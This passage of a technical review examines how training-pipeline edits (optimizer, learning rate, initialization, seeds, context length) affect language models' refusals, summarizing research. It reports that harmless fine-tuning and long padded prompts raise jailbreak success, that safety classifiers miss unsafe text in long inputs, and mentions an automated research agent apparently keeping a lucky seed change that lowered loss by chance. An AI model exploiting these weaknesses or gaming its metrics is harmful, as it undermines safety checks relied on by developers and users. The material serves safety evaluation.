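A ← aA + (1 − a)W,

where a sets how much of the old average to keep. Kim and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that A retains something of the original model, which refused harmful requests reliably.

The formula as printed doesn't support this explanation well. The 2.70% figure is for a = 0.25, although the paper's description of the setup gives a as 0.1. With a = 0.25, the original model's share of the average is a quarter after one update, a sixteenth after two and less than a millionth after ten, so by the end of training A would be almost identical to the latest weights. If the program instead copies A back into W after every update, each step becomes a quarter shorter, which amounts to a lower learning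 rate. Anyone who wants to use the method should test the exact code they plan to run.

In a simpler experiment that is easier to interpret, Kim and colleagues mixed the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. With a half-and-half mixture, attack success appears to have fallen below 3%, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. Keeping too much of the original weights can make the model less useful. In the averaging method, raising a to 0.4 eliminated successful attacks but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

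### Is there a safety basin?

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, which they take from earlier work. The basin is the range of weights around those of the original chat model within which the model still refuses harmful requests. The model remains useful over a wider range, so large or noisy training steps can produce a model that is still useful but no longer reliably refuses harmful requests.

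They offer two pieces of evidence. As they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while usefulness declined only slowly. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on those of their fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original.

But distance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. One method they compared penalizes large changes to the weights, which should keep a model in the basin. It lowered attack success on Dolly only from 15.96% to 14.42% and made no difference on Alpaca. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but the result suggests that the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

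Direction is central to the account of Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. For a small change Δθ in the weights, they approximate the damage to a skill such as refusing by

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F measures how sharply the model's answers change when the weights move in a given direction. F is large in a few directions and small in most others. A long move in a harmless direction may do nothing, while a short one in a sensitive direction ruins the skill.

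In a space this large, training on mathematics would seem unlikely to hit one of the few sensitive directions by accident. Springer and colleagues argue that it can drift into them anyway, because the gradient turns as the weights move. After training for a time t,

Δθ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms,

where g is the initial gradient and H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, Hg may not. The movement into them then grows with t², and since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Twice as much training would do sixteen times the damage.

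This could explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse, but the law is weakly supported. The proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the result doesn't follow without a further argument that the error is smaller. The experiments don't track damage over time either. They show that F is concentrated in a few directions and test whether overlap with those directions predicts which datasets cause harm. Overlap mostly predicted harm when training changed all the weights, but did not clearly do so with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

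The law also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that training more slowly for longer has a benefit. For very small steps, t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves t unchanged, so the theory predicts no benefit. The benefit may come from the size of individual steps, the noise in each batch and the way AdamW rescales gradients, which the theory leaves out because it treats training as a smooth path.

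Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. They tested one learning rate per model: 0.0001 for Qwen3-1.7B, five times Kim and colleagues' starting value, and 0.00005 for Llama-3.2-3B, 2.5 times that value. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning all of the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised Llama's score from 1.11 to 1.38 and Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.42. Llama's score after LoRA training on the same problems was 1.10, so some fine-tuning leaves refusals intact, at least by this measure.

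In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal states to find out why fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which took 25 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with extra refusal training, the same 100 examples raised attack success from zero to 59.6%. The researchers then copied that version's final-layer internal state from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing over complying. The model still recognized harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turned that recognition into a refusal.

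Ten examples of refusals were also enough to undo the damage, bringing attack success back to zero. This fits poorly with the idea that a model outside the basin has forgotten its safety training, although the basin may still describe where refusals fail.

Guo and colleagues present their account as an alternative to Kim and colleagues' emphasis on settings, but they didn't vary the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning, so both accounts could be right. They used the highest rate that Kim and colleagues tried on the larger Llama model, and their model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. That suggests these 25 updates damaged the model in general. A team that monitored MMLU would have noticed a problem in this case.

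They also tested two gentler methods. With LoRA, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. With an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, the rates were 63.3% and 68.5%. A short trial can therefore make a fine-tuning method look much safer than it will be in the full run.

Training settings may matter little when the data itself teaches bad behaviour. Training on narrowly bad data can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different learning schedules on data such as risky financial advice and found that they made little difference. Misbehaviour depended mostly on how low the training loss had fallen, so models that learned the bad advice more thoroughly misbehaved more. A gentler schedule may therefore protect a model from such data only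 by teaching it less. With harmless data, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a model can learn the task without learning to comply with harmful requests.

### Replacing AdamW with Muon

Muon reaches a given pretraining loss with less computing power, roughly half as much in some studies. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, give the most favorable evidence on whether it also produces a better model. They trained GPT-2 models of 124 million and 354 million weights with Muon and with Adam, then tested them on text with typing errors (added, missing or swapped letters, and neighboring keys pressed by mistake). The Muon models predicted the damaged text better in every case. They also did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions.

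Part of this advantage may come from Muon's lower loss, because Ruan and colleagues gave the optimizers equal training budgets instead of stopping them at equal loss. To address this, they prove that when Muon and Adam train a simple linear classifier to the same training loss, Muon separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answer by a wider average margin. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, no momentum and an idealized arrangement of features, so it shows that such a difference is possible but not how large it would be in a language model.

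A model that handles typing errors better won't necessarily handle disguised harmful requests better. To predict misspelled text, a model has to recover the intended words. A model that does this more reliably might recognize that a misspelled request is harmful and refuse it, or it might understand the request and help. Which happens depends on the refusal training, which Ruan and colleagues didn't study.

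Fine-tuning can give worse results when it uses a different optimizer from pretraining. Qu and colleagues trained two nanochat models of 561 million weights, one with Muon and one with Adam, to similar CORE scores. They then fine-tuned each with both optimizers on Wikipedia text. Each model did best with the optimizer that had pretrained it, and its best learning rate was lower with the other optimizer.

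The effect also appeared in Llama 2-7B, a model pretrained with Adam. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, after which it scored 61.7% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. On tests of common sense, which the new data didn't cover, the original model averaged 63.5%, the Adam version 56.8% and the Muon version 55.4%, so the Muon version had learned less and forgotten more. On mathematics and code, Muon also turned the weights five to seven times as far from their original direction as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. When the researchers fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the two optimizers did equally well on common sense, so Muon's disadvantage depends on the task.

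Liu, Wang and Zhang found the same pattern across many learning rates. They plotted how much each model learned in fine-tuning against how much it forgot, measured by the rise in its loss on the pretraining text. For the same amount of learning, models forgot least when they kept their pretraining optimizer, whether that was AdamW or Muon. Models fine-tuned with SGD forgot considerably more. The result held on mathematics, programming and general instructions with GPT-2, and on mathematics with Llama 2-7B, where only AdamW could match the pretraining optimizer.

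The two papers disagree about LoRA. Qu and colleagues recommend it because it limits how far a mismatched optimizer can disturb the original weights, and in their tests it closed most of the gap between Adam and Muon. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model with the matching optimizer and a suitable learning rate learned at least as much and forgot less. Kim and colleagues' refusal results are consistent with this finding. LoRA gave an attack success rate of 3.7%, close to the 4.6% from full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings.

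Keeping Muon throughout avoids the mismatch but may have another drawback. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that Muon gave GPT-2 a lower loss on all three tasks before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Muon kept its lead on general instructions, but the lead shrank on programming, and Muon did slightly worse on mathematics. They suspected that Muon memorizes examples before it has learned the patterns in them.

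To test this, they mixed ordinary text with sequences of shuffled tokens. Shuffled text has no grammar to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it.

| Optimizer | Final training loss | Next token right, ordinary text | Next token right, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 88.9% | 65.0% |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| SGD | 2.310 | 93.4% | 32.9% |

Muon had the lowest loss but the worst accuracy on ordinary text, while SGD had the highest loss but the best accuracy. However, the test used text from the training set, so it measures what the models retained, not how they handle new sentences.

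If models trained with Muon do tend to memorize, they might learn to refuse the requests in their refusal training data without learning to refuse similar requests worded differently. This is a guess, but a reviewer can easily check it by testing the model on harmful requests worded quite differently from those in the training data.

A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers is a more immediate reason for care. Suppose an agent replaces AdamW with Muon in pretraining and leaves the fine-tuning script alone. The edit changes no safety data, but AdamW now fine-tunes a model pretrained with Muon, possibly at a learning rate that has become too high. Qu and colleagues showed that this combination disturbs what the model learned earlier, and Kim and colleagues showed that overly strong fine-tuning reduces refusals. Neither paper tested the two effects together. A team considering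 the edit should therefore retune the learning rate of every later stage and run the refusal tests on the finished assistant.

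## Judging a change of initialization against ordinary variation

Before training, a program sets most of a model's weights to random numbers. An agent can change these starting weights either by changing the seed, which draws new numbers by the same rule, or by changing the rule, usually to make the numbers larger or smaller.

Wang (2026) lists nanochat's rules for initializing weights on a personal blog. The input embeddings are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The output embeddings are drawn from one with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the untrained model gives every token about the same probability. The matrices that produce each block's output start at zero, so the block initially passes its input through unchanged. An agent can tune any of these numbers.

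Prime Intellect's agents, for example, were free to change the initialization. Some seeds lower the loss by chance, so an agent that can also edit the seed may keep one that does. According to a commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread on autoresearch, the last improvement on the project's chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". One comment is weak evidence, but the loop would be expected to keep such a change. There is no reason to expect a gain from changing the seed to reappear in a larger model.

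The evidence on how initialization affects behavior is much better for new random draws of the initial weights than for new rules for drawing them. For new draws, researchers have counted refusals in 150 models from 75 separate pretraining runs. Studies of new rules have measured prediction, reasoning and knowledge in models without refusal training.

### A new scale

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, drew every starting weight from a bell curve with standard deviation

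σ = d^(−γ),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual choice is close to γ = 0.5, and they recommend γ = 1. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, that shrinks the typical starting weight from 0.022 to 0.0005.

Smaller starting weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced the smaller gain in the larger model to a small constant in the normalization step, which outweighed the signal once the weights became tiny, and to a tendency to put too much attention on the first token. When they shrank the constant and added a gate to the attention output, the gain came back and lasted as models grew. With the usual starting weights, the same two edits made almost no difference. An initialization edit that seems useless alone can therefore help when combined with other edits, so a reviewer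 needs to test the combination that will go into the pipeline.

Smaller initial weights don't always improve training. Hang and colleagues estimate that the layers' combined contribution, relative to the input they add to, starts at about d^(1−γ). For d = 2,048, that is 45 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 0.02 at γ = 1.5. The loss improved as γ rose to 1 and then got worse, because the layers could barely change their input early in training. But nanochat trains well even though its blocks contribute nothing at the start, probably because only the output matrices are zero. A result about one initialization rule may not carry over to a pipeline that uses another.

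The gains were also uneven. Across 4 billion tokens of validation text, most predictions changed little or got slightly worse, while a minority improved a lot. The improved predictions were mostly for moderately difficult tokens that depend on the earlier text. In the 1.5-billion-weight model with both fixes, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K and from 8.8% to 13.0% on a trivia test, but stayed at 40.2% on a test of social common sense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that changing the optimizer shifted the loss almost equally on every batch of text, but averaging over a batch could hide such differences between tokens.

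Experiments on very small models suggest that the scale of the initial weights affects what kind of solution a model learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Depending on the initialization scale, the models either learned the operations themselves or memorized the answer for each combination. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) compared three scales on a mixture of memory and reasoning tasks and found that smaller starting weights produced a stronger bias towards reasoning. However, *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) proves that in a simplified model with small starting weights and no weight decay, memorization grows faster at first. The outcome therefore seems to depend on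 the rest of the training recipe as well as the initialization scale.

If the same bias extended to refusal training, a smaller initialization scale might help a model refuse requests worded differently from its training examples. These studies give a reviewer some evidence of how a new scale affects capability, but none of them tested its effect on refusals.

### Which requests a model fails to refuse

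A reviewer who tests the new model will almost certainly find that it answers some harmful requests that the old one refused, but this would happen even if nobody had changed the pipeline. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this ordinary variation.

The experiment started from 75 pretrained models in DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. The models cover 25 data recipes, which differ in source text, filtering and mixing, with three pretraining seeds for each recipe. Each model has a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Each then went through the same SFT and DPO twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 finished models. The SFT examples included refusals.

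Each model answered 3,212 disguised harmful requests 20 times. The judge model WildGuard labeled every answer as a refusal or not, which gave each model a failure rate on each request. Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even the measured rates of two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how closely the failure rates from one half of its answers match those from the other half. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.930 and both reliabilities are 0.944, the corrected correlation is 0.985.

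| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Chance that a request one model nearly always fails is also one for the other | Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of requests, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

"Nearly always" here means at least nine answers in ten. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 data recipes. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

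The squared correlation between two models' failure rates is the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other's can predict. It is 97% for two models from the same pretraining run and 66% for two runs on the same data. Models from different runs therefore still tend to fail on the same requests, but about two in five of one model's near-certain failures are not near-certain for the other. Even two models from the same run disagree on a quarter of these requests, partly because a request with a failure rate near 90% can land above or below the cutoff by chance.

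The pattern also held when Chang and colleagues replaced the refusal examples with other public safety data, and in smaller models with 150 million and 300 million weights. A more serious worry is that WildGuard, the judge, overcounted failures. It counted 52.8% of the answers as failures, but after checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated the true figure at about 27.8%. Most of its errors were refusals that it labeled as compliance.

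Models from the same pretraining run write very similar answers, so a judge that makes the same mistakes on them could make the models look more alike than they are. To check for this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher with WildGuard's labels on the same answers. The 95% interval for the difference with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

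### Repeating a run with the same seed

Giving the old and new pipelines the same seed would probably not avoid this problem. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the models twice more with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and data order identical. Finished models from different runs of that seed correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. On harmless requests, where a refusal would be over-refusal, runs from the same seed agreed slightly less than runs from different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851).

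The runs diverge because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly, and training amplifies the difference. In short test runs from identical starting weights, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after one update and by about 2% after 100. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first repeat's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with another seed.

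Chang and colleagues also ran two partial repeats to separate the effects of the starting weights and the data order. One used the starting weights from the first original run and the data order from the second, and the other did the reverse. Sharing either one did not detectably raise the correlation, which was 0.822 for pairs that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only their data order and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

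A small effect could still exist. The intervals around these differences are narrow, about −0.008 to 0.006, but they reflect uncertainty from the choice of requests, not from the choice of runs. Leaving out one pretrained model at a time gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. The pairs that shared one factor also compared runs on different hardware, which could have hidden a slight similarity.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) approached the question from the other side, by varying the starting weights and the data order of small models. Both changed how the models handled unfamiliar inputs, by similar amounts, while accuracy on familiar inputs stayed the same. This fits with Chang and colleagues' result, because changing either factor starts a different run. (Shared starting weights can matter more in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.)

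### How often a model fails

The data affects a model's average failure rate much more than it affects which failures the model has. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in average rates to the data recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). These shares are rough, and they also depend on which recipes were compared, since a more varied set would give the data a larger share.

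The other half of the variation is enough to mislead a team that trains one model with each pipeline. A single model's average failure rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data recipe. The difference between two such models therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.44), so a five-point gap would be unremarkable even if the edit had no effect. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the error from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

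The loss varied much less. Across pretraining runs on the same data, its standard deviation was 0.0125, and its average was about 2.66 for the main data recipe. Given that variation, the gain of 0.003 that Hang and colleagues found in their larger model before the fixes could easily be chance, while the gain of 0.05 in their smaller one probably isn't, though their models and text differed from those in these runs. An agent can thus detect a small improvement in loss with far fewer runs than a reviewer needs to detect a small change in refusals.

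### Variation from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds variation even when every run starts from the same model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights on Dolly and on Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. The most extreme case was the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, where the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 requests.

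Some of that range comes from chance, because the models picked their words partly at random and could have answered differently if asked again. It is also the widest gap across several models, datasets and checkpoints, so most comparisons varied less. In every combination, fine-tuning made the model fulfill substantially more unsafe requests, so the effect was large enough to detect despite this variation.

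This helps in judging the single-run results on learning rate and batch size. Kim and colleagues' improvement of 11 points with Llama on Dolly is only slightly larger than Fraser and colleagues' widest gap, and on its own it could be partly due to chance. But attack success fell in all four of their combinations of model and data, by 50 points in one of them, and chance is unlikely to explain that. The rise of 69 points that Guo and colleagues found is far too large to be explained by a change of seed.

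Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, learned about seeds the hard way. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. Then they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-weight Qwen model with three seeds:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
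|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had tested, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The only accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point drop from adding a second phase of training that included answers without reasoning. They could establish this drop because they compared 15 separately trained models instead of two. Three seeds give only a loose estimate of the variation, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't test refusals.

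Their table also shows that some behaviors vary much more than others. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, while the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A reviewer therefore needs to measure run-to-run variation separately for each behavior, using the unchanged pipeline, rather than apply the variation in accuracy to refusal or honesty.

### Whether larger models agree more

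The models in Chang and colleagues' experiment are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might resemble each other more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds each. They measured how far apart two models' predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

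D = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The sum covers every possible next token, so unlike the loss it also picks up disagreement about tokens that didn't come next. It is zero only if the models agree completely.

The models barely changed for about 16 updates. By update 256 they had all learned how common each word is, and their predictions had become very similar. Between updates 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, each in a different way, and their predictions diverged sharply. After that they slowly converged again. The loss fell throughout, so models can become less alike while all of them get better at predicting text.

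Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models' predictions became more alike for common words and grammatical ones such as "the", but for rare words they differed more at the end of training than before it began.

Chang and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. The drop in correlation from a new pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, and all three figures come from a single data recipe. Their estimate of 3.44 points may therefore be too high for a frontier model, but a team shouldn't assume a smaller figure without measuring it. Testing much larger models takes a lot of computing time. They cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 processor-hours.

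### Reading a changed list of failures

Suppose an agent changes the initialization scale and the team pretrains a new model. Of 100 requests that the old model nearly always failed to refuse, about 40 are no longer near-certain failures, and other requests have replaced them. Chang and colleagues saw the same turnover when they changed only the seed. Any edit that requires a new pretraining run will change which requests fail, even if it only makes the code faster, so the team can't conclude from the changed list that the edit shifted the model's tendency to refuse.

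A shift in disposition should produce a difference that persists across several runs of both pipelines. The difference might be a higher average failure rate, or a cluster of new failures on one subject, such as weapons, that reappears in each new run. Such a cluster can form without changing the average, so a reviewer should check both.

The new failures still matter for deciding whether to release the model, because they are weaknesses of that model even if the edit didn't cause them, and tests of its predecessor may have missed them. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models on 91 ways of disguising a request. The same way was the most effective for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The researchers suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own search for weaknesses.

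Changes confined to post-training are easier to judge because both models can start from the same pretrained weights. Chang and colleagues made one such change themselves, making SFT 3.12 times as fast by altering how it divides its data about weights and gradients among eight processors. The arithmetic was the same apart from the order and grouping of some sums. They first tried several settings for 50 updates each and rejected one because its loss differed too much from the old setup's.

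They then retrained 12 models with the faster setting, keeping each one's pretrained weights and post-training seed. The failure rates of the old and new versions correlated at 0.9999 after correction, and refusal rates on the seven sources of test requests changed by at most 2.23 points. Reordering the training examples in this setting still leaves a correlation of about 0.98, so the reviewer would have good reason to suspect a post-training edit that lowered it to 0.8.

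## Judging a change of context length or document packing

Context length can affect a model's behavior in two ways. A trained model may refuse a harmful request sent alone but comply when the same request comes with a long document. Training on longer or shorter stretches of text may also change how a model responds to all prompts, including short ones. An agent that edits a pipeline changes the length used in training, but most safety research has varied the length of the prompt, so its results don't directly show whether a reviewer should accept the edit.

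### Why long windows cost more

Attention compares each token with all the earlier tokens within the context length, or window. A window of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons. One window of 8,192 tokens needs about 33.6 million, while four windows of 2,048 tokens, which hold the same amount of text, need about 8.4 million. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation per token regardless of window length, so total computation falls by a smaller proportion.

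One way to save is to start training with a short window and lengthen it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, set the window at training step t to

w(t) = min(w_end, w_start + ⌊αt⌋).

In the main setting, the context window started at 32 tokens, grew by one token every eight steps, and reached its full 8,192 tokens about 64% of the way through training. This cut training time by 13%. A similar schedule with a final window of 32,768 tokens cut it by 22%.

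The schedule usually improved the models too. With the 32,768-token window, a model with a billion weights averaged 54.3% on standard tests, compared with 50.7% without the schedule, and 13.5% on long-text tests, compared with 9.7%. A sudden switch worked much worse. A model that used a 4,096-token window until the last 3% of training scored 52.9% on the standard tests but only 2.7% on the long ones. Judged by the standard tests alone, it would have looked better than the model trained without the schedule. None of the tests measured refusal, and Zhu and colleagues didn't train the models as assistants.

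Validation loss can also mislead here, because a model with a longer window has more earlier text to predict from. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured every model's loss on the same short windows. If an agent tests each model on its own window length, the losses aren't comparable.

Another saving comes from sliding windows, which limit how far back each token can attend, for example to 1,024 tokens in experiments for *KORMo* (2025), an open Korean language model. Karpathy's agent tuned the window width. The speedrun's bug is a reason for reviewers to check that this setting takes effect.

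### Longer prompts

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 documents averaging 5,424 words, each paired with an instruction likely to draw an unsafe answer. Each model answered each instruction twice, once with it placed before the document and once after, and passed only if both answers were safe. *LongSafety* also tested the models on the instructions alone.

This makes the long test stricter than the short one. If a model answers safely with probability p in each position, the probability that both answers are safe could be as low as 2p − 1. The last column below applies this formula to the score without a document to show how far the scoring rule alone could lower it.

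| Model | Safe without a document | Safe in both positions | Lowest score the rule alone could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 48.4% |

The scoring rule could therefore explain most of Claude's drop, but not Qwen's or Llama's. Some of the remaining drop may come from the tasks, because a model asked to summarize illegal methods has less to work with without a document.

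Lu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. All four models they checked were least safe with a relevant document, and safer with random words or an unrelated document of the same length. They then varied the length, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. Llama's safety fell steadily as the text grew. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little as more text was added.

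Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents on much longer inputs. They gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and padded the inputs with up to 200,000 tokens. They used the easiest versions of the tasks, which had step-by-step instructions, so that failures would reflect input length more than ability.

With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as the input approached its maximum length.

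These shifts may not reflect a change in willingness to help with crime. At 200,000 tokens, Grok refused less often but scored zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models may also have contributed to the shifts. A long-prompt test therefore needs harmless tasks of the same length alongside the harmful ones.

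One proposed explanation for weaker refusals is that a fixed total of attention is divided among all the tokens in the context. Suppose a token in a safety instruction gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. It receives half of the attention among 100 ordinary tokens, but only about 1% among 10,000. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) proposes that a model's own long reasoning dilutes early safety instructions in this way. Dilution can't be the only factor, since GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as its input grew.

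Dilution also affects the automatic judges that score such tests. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that safety classifiers caught 76% of unsafe texts when inputs were 250 words long, but 25% when they were 32,000 words long.

### Extending a model's window

Developers often train a model with a moderate window and extend it later. Many models encode positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. The attention between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and a model trained on short windows has never handled long distances. Position interpolation, which *PoSE* (2023) describes, squeezes the new positions into the old range. In its simplest form it replaces position m with

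m / α, where α = new length / old length.

If the window grows fourfold, neighboring tokens end up a quarter of a position apart. This closer spacing applies to short prompts too, so a reviewer can't assume that extending the window leaves the model's behavior on them unchanged. Developers usually train the model further to help it adjust.

Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, extended the context length of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They trained it on a billion tokens, with extra weight on long documents, using a more refined way of rescaling positions. Then they fine-tuned it on 100,000 short examples of general conversation, mathematics and programming. The extended models averaged between 61.0% and 62.5% on standard tests, compared with 61.5% for the original.

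Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work "does not address safety alignment". Their recipe puts an assistant through two further stages of training on ordinary data, which is a good reason to check whether it becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. The steady benchmark scores don't rule this out. The learning rate for the long-text stage, 0.00003, was 1.5 times the starting rate in Kim and colleagues' experiments with harmless data. The batches and data were very different, so this comparison doesn't predict how large any loss of refusals would be.

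There is little direct evidence on whether extending a model's context length changes its refusals. The closest experiment is by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, a separate project with the same name as Lu and colleagues' test. They wrote safety examples that averaged 40,900 tokens, then made a short version by removing the documents and keeping the questions and answers. They mixed each version, and each of two existing sets of short safety data, separately with LongAlign, a general set of long-document instructions. Each model's score is how often it chose the safe answer to multiple-choice questions with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

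| Training data added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| LongAlign and HH-RLHF (short safety data) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| LongAlign and BeaverTails (short safety data) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongAlign and the new examples without documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongAlign and the new examples with documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on short safety data and general long documents doesn't make a model safe in long contexts. Their results for the two existing datasets support this. But their new examples produced more than 60% of their gain without the documents, so the choice of questions and answers seems to have mattered more than the length of the examples. Five of the test's ten task types also appeared in the new training data.

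The experiment doesn't show how extending the context window affects refusals, because both models could already handle long inputs. It also didn't include a model trained on LongAlign alone, which would have shown whether long-document training by itself makes a model less safe. A team that extends a model's context window should therefore run its own refusal tests before and after, with both short and long prompts.

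### Long examples in fine-tuning

The length of fine-tuning examples may affect whether a model relies on its prompt or on knowledge stored in its weights. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same long-context model separately on five datasets, two with short examples and three with long ones. The models trained on long examples averaged 57.8% to 58.3% on ordinary short tests, compared with 53.4% and 57.5% for those trained on short examples.

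Zheng and colleagues then put false claims in the prompt. For example, they told the model that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang was a new city in the USA, then asked whether it was in China. A model trained on short conversations from UltraChat gave the true answer 99.8% of the time. One trained on long examples from ChatQA2 gave it 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on a mix of the two datasets scored in between.

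This is a large shift in a behavior close to honesty, and the average test scores did not show it. But length may not be the cause, because ChatQA2 is built around answering questions from supplied documents, which would teach a model to trust its prompt at any length. A fairer test would use long and short versions of the same examples, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Cutting documents apart

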